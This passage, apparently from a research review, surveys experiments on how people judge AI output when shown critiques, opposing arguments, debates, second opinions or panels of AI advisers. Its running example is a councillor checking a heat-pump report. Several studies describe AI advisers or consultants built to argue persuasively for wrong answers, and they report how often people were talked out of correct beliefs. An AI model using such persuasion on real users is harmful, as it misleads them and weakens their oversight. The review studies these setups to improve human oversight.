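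Checkers who know the subject may do better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. The case files averaged about 55 pages. For each requirement, an AI gave a recommendation with quotations or tables highlighted in the original documents. Students with this help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than students without it, and gained most where they had to search through many pages.

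This shows that a verdict can help when people can easily check the evidence behind it. But no group saw the quotations without the recommendations, so the verdicts may have added nothing. Also, the students were checking court filings rather than an AI's work.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot mistakes by a panel of three AI agents that together rate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the panel's output, and experts caught 44% of them while objecting to 10% of the correct output. By the odds calculation from the theory section, an expert's objection would multiply the odds that the panel was wrong by 4.4. Yet the experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the panel was wrong and 17% where it was right. An expert who spots the panel's mistake has good reason to keep their own rating, so a low rate of changes doesn't mean that the experts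 failed to notice the errors.

### How far paid raters resemble ordinary users

Raters in these experiments probably check more carefully than most users. Google DeepMind's raters completed a tutorial, passed a quiz and read warnings about the assistant's mistakes. Irons and colleagues excluded people who skipped too much of the supporting information. The councillor has had no such tutorial or warnings, and he opened the report to learn about heat pumps rather than to find errors.

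The raters also encountered errors much more often than a user of a good product would. The assistant was wrong about 39.5% of Google DeepMind's difficult sentences, and the AI was wrong about half of the claims in the study by Warren and colleagues. Finding mistakes that often gives people a reason to keep checking, which a user may stop doing after reading twenty sound reports. For both reasons, these experiments may understate how much ordinary users over-rely on an AI reviewer.

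On the other hand, users may know and care more about the subject than the raters did. A councillor who has visited homes with heat pumps could recognise a doubtful claim without help. In that respect he is more like Google DeepMind's practised raters, for whom evidence made no measurable difference and seeing the full output with confidence did harm.

Long reports also take a long time to check. Google DeepMind's raters judged about 14 sentences an hour, so a report of 100 sentences would take about seven hours. Developers can't expect users to read quotations for every sentence, so a product has to show only a few. A critic could select them by flagging the claims it doubts.

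But a user who sees evidence beside only three claims will guess that the critic objected to them, even if the product shows no verdict. In Google DeepMind's experiment, every sentence came with the same kind of help, so raters got no such hint, and we can't tell whether evidence would work as well if it appeared only beside claims a critic had flagged. Jain and colleagues also divided their results by whether the assistant was right, not by whether it objected to the sentence, so we can't tell whether false alarms or mistaken approvals misled raters more.

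## Experiments in which an AI argues against the answer

Researchers sometimes tell an AI to argue against an answer whether or not it has found anything wrong, as devil's advocates have long done in committees. The councillor's research tool could ask a second AI for the best possible case against the heat-pump report.

An AI that must always object will object to right and wrong answers alike, so the user can learn only from the argument itself, by judging whether it identifies a real fault. Such an AI would object to the −20 °C claim even if the cited page supported the claim. A critic that flags wrong answers more often than right ones, by contrast, gives the user a reason for doubt before they read its objection.

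Experiments that assign an AI to argue against an answer show well how people respond when a fluent objection is wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much a critic's objections help on average. They also differ considerably from showing users a critic agent's verdict, because in most of them the AI opposes the participant's own answer or argues about two answers that no product has endorsed.

### Explanations for and against a claim

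In an early experiment of this kind, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 people into five equal groups and asked each person to judge 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers. One group read a single GPT-3.5 explanation of each claim, which included a verdict. These verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. Another group read two GPT-3.5 explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

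The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether the single explanation was right.

| Help shown | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing explanations for both sides instead of one raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right. Based on those figures, two explanations lead to higher average accuracy than one only if the single explanation is right less than 60% of the time. Google DeepMind's one-round test of two opposing outputs had a similar result.

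Participants also wrote down how they had decided. In 42% of cases they had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27% they had noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue the side it was given. This failure showed readers which answer the model favoured, a clue they would not get from a model that can argue either side fluently.

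### A devil's advocate against the user's first choice

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI that always opposed the user. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They chose a category, received help from the AI and chose again. The AI took one of three roles:

- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
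- The analyser highlighted the evidence for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without choosing between them.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the user's choice and suggested another category to consider. It did this even when the underlying model agreed with the user.

Half of the groups worked with a model that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 65% of the time. People working alone were right about 80% of the time.

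People over-relied on the devil's advocate less than on the recommender when the model was weaker, but under-relied on it more when the model was stronger. The recommender led to more accurate decisions than the devil's advocate did with the stronger model, as did the analyser with the weaker one. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the model was.

The over-reliance result needs some caution. Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the model was also wrong about that item. The devil's advocate never showed people the model's answer, so some of those people were not following advice. In addition, the stronger model was wrong about only two of the 20 items, which leaves very few chances to observe over-reliance on it.

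*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should challenge other AI systems' explanations, for example by pointing out biases or offering a different interpretation. This is closer to a critic agent because the target is another system's output. The paper proposes prompts but doesn't test them. It also warns that in earlier research on making people think harder about AI advice, users least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

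### Counter-arguments only when trust is high

If constant opposition tires people, a system could argue against its answer only when they are likely to accept any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this in experiments on science questions and medical diagnoses. When a participant's latest trust rating was 9 or 10 out of 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For instance, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis and then mention another possibility. No second agent was involved, and the AI raised these doubts whether its answer was right or wrong.

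The researchers compared this version with one that always gave counter-arguments and one that never did. Each version had 30 members of the public for each set of science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses. At moments of high trust, selective counter-arguments had the following effects compared with none:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 10–23% lower |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | 19–36% lower |
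| Accuracy of final decisions | 8–20% higher |

The combined measure fell by more than over-reliance did, so people don't seem to have simply become more dismissive. Counter-arguments that appeared every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users made worse decisions with them than without any counter-arguments. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest this is because people stop examining objections they see every time.

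Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test, making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance, even though the pause contained no argument. Designers should therefore compare any critique with a simple delay before attributing the benefit to the critique's content.

Another experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. The model answered each question ten times and gave the most common answer. If the user's trust was high and at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, the user saw that attempt's reasoning as a counter-argument. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in the group without counter-arguments. This setup is closer to a real critic because a counter-argument appeared only when the model's attempts disagreed, which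 is a sign of possible error.

The method would be hard to copy in a commercial product because participants learned the correct answer after every problem and reported their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, none of the five approaches they tested reliably detected high trust.

### Debate and consultancy

A lone counter-argument gets no reply, whereas in a debate two AIs argue for opposite answers and respond to each other before a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than the people do, reasoning that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI that argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time.

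*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources in every role. The judges gave an initial answer, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

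*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Its five experiments had 507 participants, of whom 92 judged a single debate on their own and 80 judged a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

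| Study | Format | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies found that debate made people more accurate and consultancy did not, though consultancy could still make them more confident. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

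The debate group's larger gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is less certain than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores also differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance with so few people. Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy overall, but most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference could be due to chance.

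Consultancy is also an unfair stand-in for a good product, because few people would use a research tool that was wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who was right, and 37% of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate consultant, one that was right about 70% of the time would match the 70.1% judge accuracy achieved with debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to 79%. Debate protects people from a wrong adviser, but on average they would do better with a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time.

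Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while longer ones worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A critic that has read the page about heat pumps would have a similar advantage over the councillor, who probably hasn't opened it.

### AI models as judges

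The same debates did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debates gave them less new information. The paper's title describes who improved, but the larger models were still more accurate than the people.

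Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with AI judges. When judging debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people, and AI judges instructed to imitate particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. The researchers had told some judges to start with a correct belief about the topic and others with a mistaken one. They then looked at judges who were outnumbered after the debate.

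| Panel | Outnumbered judges who dropped a right answer | Outnumbered judges who dropped a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of one model, a judge with the right answer was more likely to give in than a judge with the wrong one. In mixed panels, the judge with the wrong answer was more likely to give in, although only the seven-judge comparison is strong enough to rule out chance. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models. If a review committee consists of copies of one model, it is safer to record each critic's vote before any discussion, since the only critic with a correct objection may give in.

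The finding applies only to AI panels. When groups of people discussed a debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Combining votes without discussion worked better. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate.

### Advisers with a poor record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people had to be told the right answers before they learned to ignore an AI that kept arguing for wrong ones.

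Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

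The third of the four experiments was the hardest test for the adviser. About half of the 420 participants had conversations with it, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. On the last question, the adviser had to talk each participant out of the correct answer they had given most confidently. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

| Adviser's record | Correct answers revealed | Correct answers not revealed |
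|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the right-hand column could be due to chance. Without feedback, getting four wrong answers in a row did not make people less likely to accept a fifth. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, which used questions people were unsure about, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 89% of participants who got no feedback, and the helpful one persuaded 90%. In the exit survey, people rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, even though they had followed it just as readily.

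Feedback also had a drawback. The helpful adviser persuaded 67% of people to drop a correct answer they had been very sure of, because they had come to trust it. A critic with an excellent record could likewise lead users to abandon correct answers when it occasionally raises a false alarm.

A one-line hint persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42% overall. A bare "disputed" label might therefore mislead fewer users than a persuasive critique when the critic is wrong, though it would give them nothing to check.

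The councillor is like the people who got no feedback. He may never learn whether the heat pump works at −20 °C, or he may find out two winters later, after he has forgotten which AI doubted it.

### What this means for showing real critiques

The next table compares how often people corrected a wrong answer with how often they dropped a right one. Several percentages are calculated from the papers' figures. For Rahman and colleagues, the table includes only judges with mainstream views, because the paper gives the fullest breakdown for them. For Jones and colleagues, it uses the fourth experiment, in which GPT-5 argued for the truth half the time.

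| Study | Who argued | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs on opposite sides | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI, for or against the person's answer | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs on opposite sides | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI against the person's answer | 78% | 61% |
| Jones and colleagues | One AI against the person's answer | 78% | 63% |

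A single AI changed many people's minds whether it was right or wrong. When another AI could reply, people changed their minds less often, but a much larger share of the changes were improvements.

A real critic's unanswered objection resembles the single AI, except that more of its objections should be right. Suppose each question has two possible answers and users react like Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges. After an objection to the theory section's weaker producer (64% justified) or its stronger one (27%), they would end up with the right answer this often:

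| Objections that are justified | Objection alone | Objection with a reply | Ignoring the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 64% | 59% | 36% |
| 27% | 50% | 75% | 73% |

Users do slightly better with the weaker producer if they see the objection alone, but with the stronger one, an unanswered objection does real harm, which a reply from the producer prevents. In the heat-pump report, the reply might point to a table on the cited page that gives the −20 °C figure, which the councillor could check in a few seconds. These results are only a rough guide, because judges in the debates read several rounds of argument and nobody in these experiments tested a producer's reply to a real critic.

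A product that asks a second AI to argue against a report should also tell users that it did. The same critique could be introduced with "a second AI found a problem" or "we asked a second AI to argue against this report," but only the first gives users a reason to doubt the report before they read the critique.

Users who never learn the right answers can't judge a critic from experience, so the developer would have to measure its record for them against answers that experts have checked. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems described to them as more accurate. If the critique came with a note that about one in four of the critic's objections to similar reports had proved correct, the councillor might be more likely to open the cited page before deleting the claim.

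## Experiments on visible disagreement and people's decisions

An AI can cast doubt on an answer just by giving a different one. If one research tool gave the councillor −20 °C as the lowest temperature at which a heat pump works and another gave −15 °C, he would know that at least one of them was wrong.

Several experiments have shown people this kind of disagreement and recorded what they decided. In most of them, the second source, unlike a critic, answers the same question without seeing the first answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to seeing that two answers disagree than of how they would use a critique.

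### Second opinions on film reviews

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that classified 15 of them correctly.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw the verdict of another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers chose workers who had agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. The second opinion was a single word with no reasons, so it resembled a critic's verdict more than a written critique.

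Second opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI lowered over-reliance by 12.0 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.1. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews, so these figures imply a change in accuracy of

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6

percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. As Lu and colleagues point out, the net effect depends on how accurate the AI is. If people reacted in the same way to other AIs, these second opinions would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points.

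The researchers also estimated how people responded when the second opinion agreed or disagreed with the AI on a particular review. The table shows their estimates as percentages for a typical participant and review, using the workers who usually agreed with the AI.

| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
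| Disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people follow the AI much less, whether the AI was right or wrong, but one that agreed did not make them follow it more. When the AI was wrong, people whose second opinion agreed with it followed it less than people who had no second opinion. They may have seen the two disagree on other reviews and concluded that the AI was generally unreliable.

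How much people relied on the AI also depended little on how good the second opinion was. The workers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with 40% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones, so their disagreement multiplied the odds that the AI was wrong by about 2.25. For the other two groups of workers, the factor was less than 1.1, so their disagreement was almost useless as a warning. The workers who agreed with the AI least often were right on only about 42% of the reviews, worse than guessing. Yet their disagreement lowered reliance by about as much as disagreement from the better workers.

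Haste may explain some of this. Each review was nearly 300 words long, but the median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Most participants can't have read the reviews carefully, so they had little to go on except the two labels. A councillor who skims a twelve-page report before a meeting may be in a similar position.

### A second AI, or a second opinion on request

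In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the same second opinions came from another AI model. Second opinions raised under-reliance whether people thought they came from a person or an AI, and the stated source made no detectable difference.

The version closest to a good critic agent was a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first. It did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and it made people's decisions less accurate. However, human workers wrote the second AI's opinions, and a real AI would probably disagree with the first on different reviews.

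The third experiment gave people a button to request a second opinion. Just over a third of the participants who had the button used it at least once. They were not much more likely to use it when the AI was wrong. In the group whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, those who used the button requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

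Lu and colleagues compared the 31 people in that group who had used the button with participants of similar background who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who used the button and 61% among those without it, and under-reliance was not significantly higher among those who used it. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those without the button, a difference that could be due to chance. When the available opinions came from workers who usually disagreed with the AI, people who asked for them relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

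This is weak evidence that on-request opinions are better. It comes from 31 people who chose to ask, and they may have differed from the comparison group in ways that matching by background could not remove, such as effort. Across all 336 participants, access to the button increased under-reliance, even though most people never pressed it, and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Seeing the button may have made people think the AI needed checking.

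These participants had to guess when a second opinion would be useful. A product that offers critiques on request could instead mark disputed claims, so that the councillor would see "disputed" beside the −20 °C claim and know where to click.

### Panels of one, three or five AIs

With more than two advisers, people can see how widely an opinion is shared. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person on a speed date would want to see their partner again. They gave their own answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

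The AIs were small prediction programs called decision trees, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation. The AIs worked separately and did not comment on each other's answers, so the panel was a group of advisers rather than a producer with critics.

People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (68% versus 64%), but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

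The next table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer. The second column gives the chance that the majority is right if each AI is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent.

| Panel's answers | Chance that the majority is right | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
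| 2 against 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 against 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 against 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 against 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 against 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

If the AIs' mistakes were independent, a panel's reliability would depend only on the size of the majority's lead. A panel split three to two would be as reliable as a single AI, but people followed it less on every task. They also followed a four-to-one majority less than three unanimous AIs, although both lead by three. People therefore seem to give dissent more weight than it deserves. This evidence is only suggestive because different people saw the different panel sizes. The AIs had also learned from the same data, so their mistakes were not fully independent.

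A dissenting AI made people less willing to accept the majority view, whether that view was right or wrong. The table gives the results for panels of three.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: one dissent | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
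| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

These effects largely offset each other. When people initially disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 53–57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 47–51% if one AI dissented.

In panels of five, a single dissent significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. People's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones. When the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, and on two of the three tasks people became less confident in their decisions.

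Some doctors were also uncomfortable with conflicting advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). One version of the study's AI suggested several treatments to consider, and a participant wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But seven participants wrote that the AI's advice had encouraged them to think.

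Tsuchiya and Baba's unanimous panels were right more often than their divided ones, so people were right to follow them more, at least to some extent. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not choose which cases would divide the panel. The AIs probably split on harder cases, where people might have behaved differently even without seeing the split.

The number of AIs and their agreement mattered more than their presentation. In a further test with 88 of the participants, giving three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance.

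### Agreement that says nothing about accuracy

To test whether people follow agreement for its own sake, researchers have to ensure that agreement doesn't predict whether the advice is right. Mishra and colleagues did this in their used-car experiment through their choice of 64 cars. The photograph and specification assessments agreed for half of the cars and disagreed for the other half. In each half, the overall advice was right for 24 cars and wrong for eight.

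In this experiment, agreement between the assessments was not a sign that the advice was accurate. If the researchers had used a typical set of cars, with advice that was right 90% of the time when the assessments agreed and 60% when they disagreed, people who followed the advice more after seeing agreement could have been responding sensibly.

Each participant judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. The AI, GPT-5.1, assessed the photographs and the specifications in separate requests, then gave its overall advice in a third request that included both. The table compares people who saw only the overall advice with people who also saw the two assessments.

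| Assessments | Response to the advice | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more whether it was right or wrong. Visible disagreement changed almost nothing.

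Seeing agreement still raised overall accuracy by 3.8 points, because most of the advice was right:

0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8

People were too sceptical of the AI to begin with. Someone who accepted all its advice would have been right 75% of the time, but the four groups in the experiment averaged between 61.8% and 66.9%. Showing agreement could therefore improve users' decisions overall, even though it makes them worse at catching mistakes. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display would have lowered their accuracy.

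Mishra and colleagues expected the display to improve decisions most when the assessments disagreed, but their planned test did not support this. The finding that agreement and disagreement had different effects comes from a further analysis of how often people followed the advice. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures for wrong advice depend on only eight cars in each half of the set.

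The agreement also came from separate requests to one model, which could repeat the same mistake. A model's agreement with itself can be a poor sign of accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions repeatedly. When at least 80% of its attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) in which people treated sources that depended on each other as separate confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count. The councillor may therefore still be reassured when the producer and critic agree, even if he is told that they run on the same model.

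### Trivia experts with two AI teammates

Most people in these experiments were not experts, and they had little at stake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in two trivia tournaments. The players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When teams answered questions together, they first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw two AIs' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Neither AI reviewed the team's answer or the other AI's, but the players could check the explanations.

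With the AIs' help, teams improved from 42.8% correct on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. If they had always picked the better of the two AI answers, they would have reached 77.6%.

When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched 45% of the time. These rates seem to include questions the team had already answered correctly, because teams with a wrong first answer missed a right answer from an AI only 3.9% of the time.

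The team did worst when one AI repeated the team's own mistake and the other gave the right answer. It missed the right answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5%), compared with 2.0% of all other cases where a right answer was available. The 31 cases were about 3% of the chances to correct a mistake but accounted for half of the chances missed. When the team was confident in its wrong answer, it missed the right one in 17 of 21 cases.

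Support from an AI also helped teams keep right answers. Teams dropped a right answer in 0.5% of cases when at least one of the two AIs agreed with it and in 12.9% when neither did. The paper gives conflicting figures for cases where both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions to learn why they changed their minds. In 55% of the revised answers where there was a real choice, the team followed the answer the two AIs agreed on, and that answer was always right. This result makes agreement look safer than it is, because the sample leaves out questions where neither the team nor either AI had the right answer.

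In most of the other cases, the players relied on what they knew about the subject, and they were right 91% of the time. They relied on the AIs' stated confidence in about 11 cases and were right in about half of them. Over the tournament, the share of choices between disagreeing AIs that the players got right rose from 27% to 75%.

The teams and questions were not assigned at random, so the results can't show how much the agreement itself influenced anyone. AIs probably agree more often when the answer is easy to work out or recognise. But the results suggest that disagreement is less of a problem for people who know the subject and find out afterwards who was right.

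### Why disagreement did not always lower reliance

The effect of visible disagreement differed across the four studies. It lowered reliance on the AI in the film-review and panel studies, was associated with less switching in the trivia tournaments, and had no effect in the used-car study.

| Study | Who disagreed | Did disagreement suggest an error? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | An AI and another person, or a supposed second AI | Somewhat with the best workers, hardly at all with the others | Followed the AI less |
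| Tsuchiya and Baba | Separate AIs | Yes | Switched to the majority less |
| Gor and colleagues | Separate AIs | Probably | Switched less |
| Mishra and colleagues | Two assessments within one system | No | Followed the advice as much as before |

The different results in the table are unlikely to be due to how informative the disagreement was. People ignored uninformative disagreement in the used-car study, but nobody told them the right answers, so they had no way to discover that it was uninformative. In the film-review experiments, people reacted strongly even to disagreement from workers whose opinions were almost useless.

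Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what the disagreement meant, because the display did not explain it. The film-review experiments didn't explain disagreement either, but its meaning was obvious there because one of two opposite verdicts must be wrong. A used car can look well kept in its photographs and still be too expensive for its mileage, so the two assessments can differ even when both are correct readings of the evidence. People may have taken the conflict as a normal mix of good and bad points.

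The explanations in the used-car study did not resolve this, since each covered only the photographs or only the specifications. More detail might not have helped. Mishra and colleagues report that *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) found that adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

The explanation that best fits the results is the source of the disagreement. People relied less on advice when separate advisers disagreed, but not when parts of one system did. In the used-car study, the system also gave overall advice based on both kinds of evidence. There were only two possible answers, so when the assessments differed, one of them always matched the overall advice. People saw two verdicts against one, and may have assumed that the system had already resolved the disagreement.

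No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by showing all participants the same conflicting assessments of the same cars, telling half that the assessments came from two parts of one AI and the other half that they came from two separate AIs. Lu and colleagues changed the label on the second opinion from a person to an AI and found no difference, but both labels described an independent adviser.

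People's ability to check the answers may matter more to how they respond once they notice a disagreement. The trivia players could often tell which AI was right, while the film-review participants spent too little time on each review to find out. In the used-car study, people who knew more about car prices overrode wrong advice more often, but showing people the conflict did not increase how often they overrode it. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which inconsistencies within an AI's explanation made people rely less on its wrong answers in particular. Like a written critique, an inconsistency in the text gives readers something specific to examine.

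The effect of a disagreement also depends on the person's own opinion. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who contradicts the AI supports people who already doubted it. This may be why a single dissenting AI made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants so much more likely to keep their first answers, right or wrong. The councillor probably has no opinion on whether a heat pump works at −20 °C, so an objection would not support a view he already held.

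### What a critic's objection would probably do

A critic's objection should affect people more like a disagreement between separate advisers than like the conflict in the used-car study. The objection is that the answer itself is wrong, so users are less likely to mistake it for a mix of good and bad points. The effect may be weaker if the product presents the critic as one of its own components and delivers the answer anyway, because users could assume the system had checked the objection and rejected it.

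The film-review results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. When a second opinion disagreed, people became 20 percentage points less likely to follow a right answer and 24 points less likely to follow a wrong one. Suppose users reacted in the same way to the critic from the theory section, which flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and that the product showed nothing when the critic approved. With a producer that is right 80% of the time, the change in the users' accuracy would be

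0.2 × 0.7 × 24 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8

percentage points. With a producer that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about one point.

These estimates assume that people react to a critique as they did to a one-word opinion, and that silence from the critic doesn't reassure them. The councillor might learn that the critic has passed every unmarked claim, and so take the absence of a warning to mean that the producer and critic agree. In the used-car study, seeing two assessments from a single AI system agree made people less likely to catch its mistakes.

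## Studies of how visible disagreement affects stated trust

If the councillor reads a critic's objection and deletes the −20 °C claim, the deletion doesn't show what he now thinks of the research tool. He may be impressed that it caught the mistake, or he may have decided never to use it again. Researchers have to ask him, with a rating scale or an interview.

Most studies of how visible disagreement affects stated trust use a substitute for a critic's objection, such as contradictory answers from one AI, agents that argue with the user, or an AI that contradicts a doctor. Only one showed people a verifier agent's own report, and it did so outside a working product.

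### What people's answers can and can't show

Interviews can reveal opposing reactions to the same disagreement that a single trust score would combine. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, single GPT-4 answers and, separately, sets of ten answers to the same question. Their scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between one answer and ten, which means little with so few people. In the interviews, one participant said that frequent disagreement among the ten answers would lower their trust, but also that the variety made the system seem knowledgeable.

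Ratings can also be a poor guide to quality. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants who compared pairs of answers did not always put more trust in the objectively better one. Some ignored the accompanying explanations because they felt they already knew the subject.

People may even check less as their trust grows. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes people using a planning tool in which several agents share the work. Their average trust rating was 3.6 out of 7 for language models in general before the task and 5.5 for the tool. Many who had checked intermediate results early on did so less in the second half, as they hurried to finish, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

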